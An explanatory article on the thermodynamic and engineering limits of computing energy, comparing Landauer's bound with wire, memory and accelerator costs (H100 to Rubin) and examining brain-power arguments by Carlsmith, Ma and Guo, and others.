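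That energy goes into charging the wire. A wire's capacitance is proportional to its length, and Miller explains that the capacitance per centimetre depends on the proportions of the cross-section and hardly at all on its size. A coaxial cable one centimetre thick has about 1.5 picofarads per centimetre, while chip wires spaced 80 nanometres apart have about 2. Making everything smaller therefore saves energy in the transistors, but a wire of a given length takes as much energy to charge as before unless the voltage falls.

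Charging a one-centimetre wire to 0.8 volts and discharging it again loses CV², or 1.3 picojoules (pJ). A single change loses half as much. In a random stream of bits, only half the bits bring a change on average, so the average loss per bit is a quarter of CV², or 0.32 pJ. Estimates for the same wire can therefore differ by a factor of four, depending on whether they give the loss per full cycle, per change or per bit.

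Wires also carry signals between neighbouring gates. Miller cites an estimate that charging a wire only about three transistor widths long takes as much energy as switching the transistor. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reports that conventional chips lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and the amplifiers that refresh signals along them. Landauer's bound does not include any of this loss.

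Engineers can reduce this loss by lowering the voltage or by sending the signal as light. At 0.1 volts, the same wire would lose 64 times less than at 0.8 volts, if the receiver could still read the signal reliably. Light avoids charging the line. In Miller's example, a pulse of about 2 × 10^-16 joules falls on a tiny detector and produces enough voltage to switch a transistor directly. That is thousands of times less than CV² for the one-centimetre wire, and it does not grow with distance as long as little light is lost. Miller's target for links of 1 centimetre to 10 metres was higher, about 10^-14 joules per bit. Reaching it would also require removing the timing and multiplexing circuits that used about 2 × 10^-12 joules per bit in the links of 2016.

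### Fetching numbers from memory

Fetching data from a separate memory chip uses the most energy. The table combines figures from Miller and from Ho and colleagues.

| Item | Energy (joules) | Multiple of kT ln 2 at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a random bit, at the bound | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Bit energy of 1 eV | 1.6 × 10^-19 | 56 |
| Switching a CMOS gate | 5 × 10^-17 to 3 × 10^-15 | 17,000 to 1,000,000 |
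| Energy stored in one memory cell | 10^-14 | 3.5 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 pJ. Fetching one 16-bit number from external memory takes 16 × 5 = 80 pJ, about 530 times as much. An author who counts only arithmetic can therefore be wrong by more than two orders of magnitude about a real machine. But it would be just as wrong to add 80 pJ to every operation, because a chip can use a number many times once it has fetched it:

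energy per operation = 0.15 pJ + 80 pJ ÷ (operations per fetched number)

When a neural network processes one input, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a weight fetched from memory serves two operations. If the chip processes a batch of inputs together, each fetched weight serves two operations per input.

| Inputs processed together | Energy per FLOP (pJ) | FLOP/J | Share due to fetching weights |
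|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 99.6% |
| 16 | 2.7 | 3.8 × 10^11 | 94% |
| 256 | 0.31 | 3.3 × 10^12 | 51% |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 6.3 × 10^12 | 6% |

These figures leave out the other data and all movement within the chip. Efficiency varies by a factor of 250 across the rows, even though the hardware and arithmetic are the same in each.

More recent figures slightly change the comparison between memory and arithmetic. Lee and Bruck (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, give 250–450 pJ for a 64-bit access to high-bandwidth memory, the kind that sits beside the processor in AI accelerators. That is 4–7 pJ per bit, or 62–112 pJ for a 16-bit number. They put a 32-bit operation in a 7-nanometre chip at 1.31 pJ, and if the energy grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.33 pJ. On that assumption, fetching a number takes 190 to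 340 times as much energy as using it in one operation. These figures date from a 2021 analysis of a Google chip, so the newest memory may use less energy. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) gives a lower ratio, of 10 to 100, for off-chip data movement in general.

Lee and Bruck's conclusion presents an engineering constraint as a physical law. They warn that the growth of AI "may be capped not by algorithms but by physics" unless computation moves closer to the data. By their own condition, a new layout would remove the cap, so physical law doesn't set it. They also note that the way energy rises with distance in their model reflects technology rather than fundamental forces.

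Putting processors inside the memory is one such layout, though its benefits vary. The manufacturer UPMEM claimed that an operation on 64-bit numbers would take 170 pJ instead of 3,010 pJ. An independent evaluation that Lee and Bruck cite found that some database operations used 11–20% less energy and others used 58% more.

### The Epoch estimate for CMOS

Ho and colleagues made the most explicit attempt to combine these costs into a ceiling. They ask how efficient CMOS could become if designers optimised it for energy alone, and they add up two terms for each 4-bit operation:

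energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

| Input | Range | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | reliable bits, with the whole bit energy lost |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier, without and with overheads |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | from a tenfold improvement to today's value |
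| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | five times the spacing of future transistors |
| Wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | one for each switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | from an optimistic minimum to an industry projection |

The factor of five for wire length comes from Nvidia's H100 chip. If all of its 700 watts went into charging wires and a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle, the average wire would be 240 nanometres long, five times the transistor spacing in chips of its generation. Ho and colleagues leave out leakage because they estimate that the fin-shaped transistors now in use would leak only about 0.01 watts in a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors. Older transistors would leak 520 watts.

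The paper's simulation then draws each input at random from its range, on a logarithmic scale, and calculates the efficiency, allowing for unknown correlations between the inputs. Over many draws, the geometric mean is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit FLOP/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The range within one standard deviation is about 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

At 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, each operation uses 2.1 × 10^-16 joules, or about 74,000 kT ln 2. Multiplying two random 4-bit integers and keeping the upper half of the product has to erase only 4.8 bits, so this ceiling is about 15,000 times lower than the one from Landauer's bound. Switches and wires account for the difference. With the inputs in the middle of their ranges, an operation takes 300 switches at about 60 kT ln 2 each, or 18,000 kT ln 2, and the wires add another 19,000 kT ln 2. The simulation's average is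 twice this sum because in most draws one of the two terms is much larger than its middle value and makes up most of the total.

Some details of the model deserve caution:

- The lowest energy per switch, 3 × 10^-20 joules, is only 7 kT. By the simple barrier formula, a bit with that barrier would flip in one attempt out of 1,400, which is far too often for ordinary logic.
- Multiplying out the most optimistic wire inputs gives 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. The paper's summary lists 1.3 × 10^18, although its discussion of leakage uses roughly 10^19.
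- The wire term covers wires inside the arithmetic unit but no external memory. At 5 pJ per bit, fetching one 4-bit number would take as much energy as 94,000 operations at the estimated ceiling.

The last point also affects the comparison with present hardware. Ho and colleagues put the H100 at 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits. To compare their ceiling at the same precision, they divide it by 16, assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, and get 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. This is 207 times the H100's figure, and their summary of the paper gives a range of 50 to 1,000. If energy grew only in proportion to the number of bits, the ratio would be about 840. The H100's 700 watts is a figure for a working product, while the ceiling assumes that data are already at hand. A whole system could therefore improve by the full factor only if memory also improved or programs reused their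 data far more.

Ho and colleagues state clearly that their estimate holds only for a particular technology. It excludes reversible and adiabatic circuits, analogue computing, optical connections, computing inside memory, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. An adiabatic chip, or one using the optical links that Miller describes, would not refute the estimate if it exceeded 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J. Conventional chips newer than the H100 close some of the 200-fold gap, but they test the ceiling only if one comes near it. The calculation starts from kT ln 2, but quoting its result as "the Landauer limit for AI chips" would be wrong by four orders of magnitude.

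### A projection in which memory updates set the limit

Training an AI model means repeatedly changing its stored parameters, and in present hardware each change uses energy. Chen and colleagues calculate how much a different kind of memory could reduce this energy use. Their example is a model with 10^15 parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain. Extrapolating from existing models, they expect its training to take 10^28 FLOP, and about 10^16 joules at the efficiency of existing systems.

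An ordinary memory keeps its energy barriers high all the time, and overcoming them takes the same energy at every update. In learning-in-memory, the barriers start low, so thermal motion and the training signal can change the parameters using little energy. The barriers rise as training settles down, so the final values last. Random errors during training do limited harm because later updates tend to correct them.

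With this method and 16-bit precision, Chen and colleagues project a total of 10^8 to 10^9 joules. Memory with fixed barriers just high enough for 16-bit precision would already fall in the upper part of that range, since it would lose 16 kT ln 2 per update, or 4.6 × 10^8 joules over 10^28 updates. Adaptive barriers reduce this to about 10^8 joules, or 3.5 kT ln 2 per update. Most of the projected gain over present systems therefore comes from assuming memory that works close to kT ln 2, whereas Chen and colleagues put practical memories at 10^-15 to 10^-12 joules per bit.

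The low figure applies to a design that supplies energy equal to the current barrier at each update. In a second design, the training signal itself drives the updates, and the formula gives 1 to 3 × 10^12 joules for the schedules the paper plots.

Chen and colleagues also treat the training problem as locally convex, meaning that the error surface near the current parameters is shaped like a simple bowl. They assume that the energy in the barriers is lost, but leave open whether adiabatic methods could recover some of it. They say they prescribe no specific method for reaching the limit.

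The most important assumption is that every FLOP counts as one memory update. In ordinary training, a parameter takes part in many operations between updates. With a million FLOP per update, the fixed-barrier memory would use 460 joules on updates instead of 4.6 × 10^8. Storing the final values of all 10^15 parameters adds only 5 × 10^-5 joules in the same model. The projection is a useful target for hardware that spends energy on a memory update at every operation, but thermodynamics does not require hardware to work that way.

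## Measuring how far current chips are from the bound

Published estimates of how far real chips are from Landauer's bound range from a factor of about 10^4 to 10^10. Real chips differ from each other by far less than that. Most of the spread arises because one author compares kT ln 2 with the energy of switching a transistor, while others compare it with the energy of an arithmetic operation, a memory access or a whole system.

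Takahashi gives one of the lowest figures, putting the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10^-17 joules. He calls this about 10,000 times the bound, but the ratio is about 3,500. At the other extreme, *Optimal Space-Time Tradeoffs for LCP-Based Similarity Retrieval* (Byriukov, 2026), a paper on searching large collections of sequences, states that current hardware operates at about 10^10 times the bound. Byriukov ran his tests on an H100, but he does not derive the figure or say which operation it refers to. The figure would fit a memory access, since fetching one 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules, or 2.8 × 10^10 times kT ln 2.

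Both figures can be roughly right for the same chip. If a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each cycle, as Ho and colleagues assume, then at its clock rate of 1.83 GHz the chip's transistors switch a total of 1.5 × 10^19 times per second. Dividing its 700 watts by that rate gives 4.8 × 10^-17 joules per switch, within a factor of five of Takahashi's figure.

| Event compared with kT ln 2 | Energy (joules) | Gap at 300 K |
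|---|---|---|
| One transistor switch (Takahashi) | 10^-17 | 3.5 × 10^3 |
| One switch in an H100, with all the chip's power included | 4.8 × 10^-17 | 1.7 × 10^4 |
| One 16-bit FLOP in an H100 | 7.1 × 10^-13 | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| One FLOP in a PlayStation 5, with the whole console's power included | 2 × 10^-11 | 7 × 10^9 |
| Fetching one 16-bit number from external memory | 8 × 10^-11 | 2.8 × 10^10 |

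### Gaps for a whole task

Byriukov also compares the bound with the energy of an entire search. Scanning all 20 million items took 4.46 joules, and scanning only the relevant one of 256 groups took 0.0145 joules. He reports that these energies are 1.6 × 10^20 and 5.1 × 10^17 times the bound for a million bit operations at 320 K. The minimum heat for erasing a million bits at that temperature is 3.1 × 10^-15 joules, so the ratios should be 1.5 × 10^15 and 4.7 × 10^12. His ratios are about 100,000 times too large, and would be correct for erasing nine bits.

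According to Byriukov, the faster search comes 300 times closer to the theoretical minimum. It does save energy, but by doing less work on the same chip. In his own formula, the minimum is proportional to the number of bits a query processes. Searching one group in 256 processes about 256 times fewer bits, so the minimum falls almost as much as the energy does, and the gap narrows only by a factor of 1.2. A gap measured per task can therefore shrink through better software even when the hardware gets no closer to the bound.

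### The H100 in full

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second and up to 700 watts. The speed has an asterisk, which in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) means "with sparsity". The rate without sparsity is half as high. Sparsity here means that the chip skips multiplications by zero. The higher rate applies only when half of the weights are zero, and it counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them. The dense rate, for which the chip performs every operation, is 989 trillion FLOP per second:

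energy per operation = 700 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) = 7.1 × 10^-13 joules

This is equivalent to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. How far it is from the bound depends on how many bits one operation erases.

| Counting rule | Bits per FLOP | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every transistor switch in a bare 16-bit multiplier counts as an erasure | 480 | 5.1 × 10^5 |
| N bits for N-bit numbers | 16 | 1.5 × 10^7 |
| Multiplying two Gaussian bfloat16 values | 9.9 | 2.5 × 10^7 |
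| One bit, by assumption | 1 | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| Inputs of a whole layer, 10,000 by 10,000 | at most 5 × 10^-4 | at least 4.7 × 10^11 |

The figure of 480 switches comes from multiplying Ho and colleagues' minimum of 30 for a 4-bit operation by 16 for 16-bit numbers. It is a count of hardware, not of the erasures the operation requires.

For a machine that discards its inputs after every operation, 16 bits per FLOP is a reasonable figure. NVIDIA describes its first matrix units as multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding up the products in 32 bits. On such a chip, a multiplication loses about 10 bits and an addition about 26, an average of 18 bits per FLOP. A factor of roughly 10^7 is therefore a fair estimate of the H100's gap from the bound.

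The 7.1 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP also depends on the version of the chip. Another version of NVIDIA's H100, the NVL, performs 835 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP per second at 350–400 watts. That is 2.1 to 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, at least 1.5 times as efficient as the 700-watt version. Part of the gap between current chips and the bound is therefore a commercial choice. Buyers have had good reason to choose the faster, less efficient version because the chip costs much more than its electricity. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000.

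A whole data centre is further from the bound than its chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes an estimate that GPUs, the processors that do the AI arithmetic, account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres. Counting all of the data centre's power instead of only the GPUs' makes the gap 2.5 times larger.

### Accelerators shipping in late 2026

The H100 is two generations behind Rubin, and NVIDIA says the system built around Rubin is in full production. The table below covers NVIDIA's three latest data-centre chips, with the H100 for comparison. All speeds are NVIDIA's dense rates. The power figure for a Rubin chip is less certain than the other figures because it comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, which reported guidance of "roughly 1.8 kW" before NVIDIA had published all of the chip's speeds.

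| Chip and maximum power | Format | Dense rate (10^15 FLOP/s) | FLOP/J | Gap at one bit per FLOP | Gap at N bits per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | 16-bit | 0.99 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^7 |
| H100, 700 W | 8-bit | 2.0 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^7 |
| Blackwell, 1,200 W | 8-bit | 5 | 4.2 × 10^12 | 8.4 × 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^7 |
| Blackwell, 1,200 W | 4-bit | 10 | 8.3 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^7 | 1.0 × 10^7 |
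| Blackwell Ultra, 1,400 W | 8-bit | 5 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 9.8 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^7 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 1,400 W | 4-bit | 15 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 3.3 × 10^7 | 8.1 × 10^6 |
| Rubin, about 1,800 W | 16-bit | 4 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 9.8 × 10^6 |
| Rubin, about 1,800 W | 8-bit | 17.5 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^7 | 4.5 × 10^6 |
| Rubin, about 1,800 W | 4-bit | 35 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^7 | 4.5 × 10^6 |

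Switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers on a Rubin chip doubles the FLOP/J but leaves the gap to Landauer's bound (last column) unchanged, because each operation has half as many bits to erase. Between the H100, released in 2022, and Rubin, the gap narrowed by a factor of 1.6 for 16-bit numbers and 3.4 for 8-bit numbers.

NVIDIA also describes a complete facility in which 40,000 Rubin chips share 100 megawatts. That is 2,500 watts per chip and 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits, hardly more than the H100 achieves when only the chip's own power is counted. Comparing a Rubin facility with a bare H100 would therefore hide most of the efficiency gain between the two chips. The facility figure may also be optimistic, because at 1,800 watts each, the GPUs would use 72% of the power, far above Epoch AI's estimate of 40% for AI data centres.

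### False gains from mixed formats

Chip makers usually present each generation in the number format that suits it best. NVIDIA writes that Blackwell Ultra offers 7.5 times the performance of the H100. This compares 15 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second with 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, since the H100 has no 4-bit mode. With 8-bit numbers on both chips, Blackwell Ultra is 2.5 times as fast. It also draws twice the power, so its FLOP/J is only 1.25 times as high.

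Sparsity can inflate a comparison in the same way. In its table comparing Blackwell and Rubin, NVIDIA lists 4-bit inference at 10 × 10^15 FLOP per second for Blackwell and 50 × 10^15 for Rubin, a fivefold gain. But NVIDIA's product page marks Rubin's figure as a sparse rate, while Blackwell's is dense. Rubin's dense rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's, and its dense FLOP/J is about 2.3 times as high.

Someone who mixes formats and sparsity could compare 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J for an H100 (16-bit, dense) with 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP/J for Rubin (4-bit, sparse) and report a 20-fold improvement in four years. Comparing dense rates in the same format gives a 1.6-fold or 3.4-fold improvement.

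In some formats, efficiency has fallen. NVIDIA gives the ordinary 64-bit rate as 34 trillion FLOP per second for the H100's generation and 33 trillion for Rubin. If both chips ran at full power, the H100 would perform about 2.6 times as many of these operations per joule as Rubin. Rubin has a higher 64-bit rate for matrix arithmetic, 200 trillion compared with 67 trillion, but it reaches that rate by combining several passes of lower-precision arithmetic.

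A buyer whose model works equally well with 4-bit numbers does get the saving that the 4-bit figures show, and NVIDIA reports that accuracy with its own 4-bit format is often within about 1% of the 8-bit result. But it is a mistake to assume that such gains can continue indefinitely, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before a single bit is left. For the same reason, Epoch AI's *machine learning hardware*, a database of more than 180 accelerators, distinguishes between number formats.

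### Turning gaps into dates

If efficiency keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time needed to close a gap is

years = doubling time × log2(gap)

In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited a doubling time for energy efficiency of 2.7 years, both for computing in general since 2000 and for 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of about two years, and Epoch AI's current page on energy use repeats the 40% figure. The table starts from the H100 in 2022.

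| Target for 16-bit operations | Gap | Doubling every 2.7 years | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, one bit per FLOP | 2.5 × 10^8 | 75 years (2097) | 57 years (2079) |
| Bound, 16 bits per FLOP | 1.5 × 10^7 | 64 years (2086) | 49 years (2071) |
| Bound, 480 bits per FLOP | 5.1 × 10^5 | 51 years (2073) | 39 years (2061) |
| Estimated CMOS ceiling | 207 | 21 years (2043) | 16 years (2038) |

Only the ceiling in the last row matters for forecasts about today's CMOS technology, because CMOS chips would reach it long before they came near Landauer's bound. A 16-bit operation at that ceiling would still use about 1.2 million times kT ln 2. An author who extrapolates the trend to 2071 assumes, usually without saying so, that another technology takes over around 2040 and continues at the same pace.

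The ceiling is uncertain. Ho and colleagues interpret their result as a 50% chance that improvement ends before reaching a factor of about 200. Across their wider range of 50 to 1,000, growth of 40% a year would reach the ceiling between 2034 and 2043.

Rubin allows a more direct comparison because the ceiling is an estimate for 4-bit operations, which Rubin performs. The ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J is about 240 times Rubin's 1.9 × 10^13. If energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, the ceiling is about 120 times Rubin's efficiency at 8 bits and 130 times at 16 bits. The three ratios differ because Rubin's efficiency doesn't rise fourfold with each halving of the number of bits, as that assumption predicts. It rises 4.4-fold from 16 to 8 bits but only twofold from 8 to 4. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would close gaps of 120 to 240 times in 14 to 16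 years from 2026.

The 40% trend has not held equally for all formats. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit efficiency doubled about every 2.2 years, close to the trend, but 16-bit efficiency doubled only about every six years. In 2024, Epoch AI listed Meta's MTIA chip at up to 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J for 16-bit numbers, almost the same as Rubin. If 16-bit efficiency continued to double every six years, closing the remaining factor of 130 would take more than 40 years. A forecast of when the gap will close should therefore use a trend measured in the same format as the gap.

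### Reading the gap as progress to come

The opposite error is to treat the distance from the bound as improvement that engineers will eventually deliver. To keep his analysis simple, Takahashi assumes that people will build any technology the laws of physics allow if they invest enough resources. He is more cautious about reversible machines, saying it is uncertain when and how they would become available. But a reader who accepts his assumption will expect a 10,000-fold improvement if the gap is 10^4, and a ten-billion-fold improvement if it is 10^10.

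A lower bound on energy rules out machines that use less, but it does not show that any machine can reach the bound. Zero is also a valid lower bound on the energy of an operation, and the gap between an H100 and zero is infinite as a ratio, but this does not mean that chips can improve without limit. Showing that a machine can approach kT ln 2 requires a design and an account of its speed, errors and wiring.

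Extrapolating past efficiency gains can produce forecasts that are far too high, because progress has already slowed once. Ho and colleagues note that modern processors perform roughly a quadrillion times as many computations per joule as ENIAC, a computer from 1946. Efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. A forecaster who extended the older trend from 2000 to 2023 would have expected a 41,000-fold gain, while the slower trend gives about 370-fold.

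The improvements in current industry plans are also too small to keep up the recent pace. Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 industry roadmap in which the spacing of transistors shrinks from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and the supply voltage falls from roughly 0.7 volts today to 0.6. The capacitance of wires per unit length, which has stayed about the same since 2007, does not fall in the roadmap. If wires shorten in proportion to the spacing, the energy to charge one falls by a factor of 1.7. Improvement of 40% a year over the same 15 years would be a factor of about 160.

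Most of the difference would have to come from using fewer switches and wires per operation, numbers with fewer bits, or new devices. Epoch AI finds that raw GPU speed has grown by only around 20% a year, with further gains from specialised matrix units and lower-precision formats. A forecast that relies on such gains needs an estimate of how many are left, which kT ln 2 does not provide.

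## Checking ceilings drawn from the brain's power consumption

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and many authors use this figure to check a compute ceiling. They correctly divide the brain's power by kT ln 2 to get the maximum number of bits it can erase per second. Some readers then mistake this maximum for an estimate of how much the brain computes. Others assume a number of operations per second that happens to be close to the maximum, and conclude that the brain is an almost perfectly efficient computer.

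### A cap on the brain's erasures

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) introduces a report on how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain does. The full report, published by Open Philanthropy, compares four ways of estimating this, including the "limit method", which is based on Landauer's bound.

Published figures for the brain's power range from 10 to 20 watts, and Carlsmith takes the higher one. The temperature is that of the body, 310 K, because the brain gets rid of its heat through the blood and the skull, and a cold room outside makes no difference. At 310 K, kT ln 2 is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules, so the cap is

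20 ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Much of the brain's 20 watts doesn't go into computing. Carlsmith cites estimates that 40% of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling, and that 17% of the energy in grey matter goes into the electrical spikes that carry signals along nerve fibres. He keeps both shares in the power figure because removing them would not change the order of magnitude. Keeping them is also safer, since a maximum should err on the high side.

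The physicists he consulted accepted the cap, though David Wolpert had some reservations. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Wolpert pointed out that the brain constantly takes in new inputs while its total entropy hardly changes, whereas Landauer's bound applies to a fall in entropy. Bits in different parts of the brain are also correlated, and the brain has more than one heat bath. The cap holds for a simplified brain that does one calculation at a time, where each new input raises the entropy and each calculation lowers it. Wolpert considered the cap a legitimate first rough bound but thought a rigorous version would take a large research project.

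### From erasures to FLOP/s

To turn the cap into FLOP/s, one has to decide how many bits a FLOP erases. Carlsmith gives two rules:

| Rule | Format | Bits per FLOP | Cap (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n bits for n-bit numbers | 4-bit | 4 | 2 × 10^21 |
| n bits for n-bit numbers | 8-bit | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 8n² bits, for existing digital multipliers | 4-bit | 128 | 5 × 10^19 |
| 8n² bits, for existing digital multipliers | 8-bit | 512 | 1 × 10^19 |

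The lower two caps assume that the brain wastes as many bits as a digital multiplier does. If it wastes fewer, these caps are too low to serve as upper bounds.

Even the higher caps assume that the brain does something like floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith explains the problem by supposing that every brick in a bridge needs a pound of mortar, and that the builders of an old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is made of bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough to build another one, but if it is made of steel, you can't work out how many bricks a replacement would need from the limit on mortar. Similarly, you can't work out how many FLOP a computer would need to replace the brain from a limit on the brain's erasures by itself.

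At the rate for the 10,000-by-10,000 neural-network layer, at most 5 × 10^-4 bits erased per FLOP, 7 × 10^21 erasures per second would in principle be enough for 10^25 FLOP/s.

The cap on FLOP/s therefore also assumes that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce it. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) gives an argument for the first assumption. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons bounce off it towards the eye, and the brain discards a great deal of information in reducing them to a decision to dodge left or right. Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, thought it very unlikely that a computer would need more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, provided the brain's computation is ordinary digital or analogue computation. He said he would find it fairly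 shocking if it weren't.

Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, expected computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). A brain that did many complicated operations per erasure would have to be close to thermodynamically reversible, which Kaplan thought unlikely for anything big and warm. Neurons produce waste heat by making their signals strong enough to stand out from noise, and they rely on diffusion, which always increases entropy.

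Michael Frank told Open Philanthropy that some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible and still contribute to thinking. Chemical reactions close to equilibrium, for example, might dissipate less than kT per useful step. He expected any such effects to be small, since the known signalling mechanisms dissipate a lot of energy. But he declined to estimate how much computing power matching the brain would take, because he is not a neuroscientist.

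Carlsmith finds the hardware arguments stronger than the arguments about algorithms, and notes that the hardware arguments depend very little on Landauer's bound. He doesn't consider the method conclusive. From all his evidence, he puts the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

### Reading the cap as an estimate

Applying the limit method to an H100 shows how large the error is when someone mistakes the cap for an estimate. At 16 bits per operation, the chip's power gives a cap of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. This cap is correct, but it is 15 million times the chip's actual speed.

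No datasheet gives the right answer for the brain, but Kaplan, Riedel and Wolpert all expected it to be far below the cap. Kaplan compared the calculation to using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Riedel's main reason was that most of what happens in the brain, such as cell maintenance, generates entropy without computing anything. He added that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

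Wolpert expected such a ceiling to be a substantial overestimate because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit. He told Open Philanthropy that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's bound. He expected neurons to be much less efficient than that, but said he didn't know.

Carlsmith's own estimate comes from the brain's known mechanisms, mainly the number of signals that cross its synapses, the junctions between neurons. He finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. This range is about four to eight orders of magnitude below the 8-bit cap. Matching the cap with H100s would take about 450,000 of them, while 10^15 FLOP/s would take half of one. (Carlsmith warns that a real machine would also need enough memory, fast access to it and the right software.)

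The cap is still useful against very high estimates. Kaplan thought it a helpful reply to people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes, or that only a detailed simulation of its biophysics would reproduce what it does. Wolpert said anyone who believes a computer needs much more than 10^22 FLOP/s to match the brain would have to address this argument.

### Assuming the number of operations

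The reverse inference starts with a number of operations and calculates how much power they need at the bound. Ma and Guo model the brain as groups of neurons arranged in spheres, whose repeating firing patterns store information. They estimate that the whole brain does the equivalent of up to 6.24 × 10^18 double-precision FLOP/s. With 128 bits erased per operation at body temperature, the minimum power is

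2.97 × 10^-21 × 6.24 × 10^18 × 128 = 2.37 watts

Ma and Guo estimate that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, and that the rest of its power goes into body heat and metabolism. This is 1.26 times the minimum, so they conclude that evolution has brought the brain almost to its limit.

The multiplication is correct, but nobody measured the 6.24 × 10^18. Ma and Guo calculate it from the amount of information the brain could store in their model:

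FLOP/s = storage capacity in bits ÷ (3 × 64 × T)

T is the time a firing pattern takes to repeat, and 3 × 64 is the number of bits in two inputs and one output. For a capacity of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, the published result implies that T is 50 milliseconds. Substituting this formula into the power calculation cancels the 64. The calculated power is then that of a brain erasing two thirds of its entire memory, about 5 × 10^18 bytes, 20 times a second.

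That capacity is the higher of two estimates from the same model. The lower one is 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, and the highest earlier estimate that Ma and Guo mention is 10^15 bytes. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs, and only its first row comes from Ma and Guo.

| Change to the calculation | Minimum power (watts) | Actual power ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 1.3 |
| 64 bits erased per operation, so that the result survives | 1.18 | 2.5 |
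| Their other estimate of computing power, 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| Whole brain's power, 20 watts | 2.37 | 8.4 |
| Their lower storage estimate | 0.0026 | 1,100 |
| Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s | 0.00038 | 7,900 |
| Highest earlier storage estimate | 0.00032 | 9,500 |

Ma and Guo also present the closeness to the limit as confirming their model, but it only shows that Landauer's bound does not rule the model out. A model with a thousandth as many operations would satisfy the bound by a wider margin.

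In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss also started from an assumed amount of computation but drew the opposite kind of conclusion. He argued that a digital computer with the brain's storage and processing would need about 10 terawatts, while the brain uses about 10 watts. Anders Sandberg replied in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) that an intelligent machine need not copy billions of neural firings. It could work directly on higher-level representations, so the energy needed to emulate a brain is a poor guide to the energy an AI needs.

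### The dispute over the brain's distance from the limit

The most detailed argument took place on the discussion site LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had said that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, placed the brain within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size. The question mattered to both because it affects how far future machines could surpass the brain.

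In the comments on the 2023 post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Yudkowsky described how neurons pass on one spike. About 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules cross the synapse, and the cell then takes them back up. Thousands of ions flow through the membrane, and the cell has to pump them out again. Because each of these steps is irreversible, he couldn't see how the brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit.

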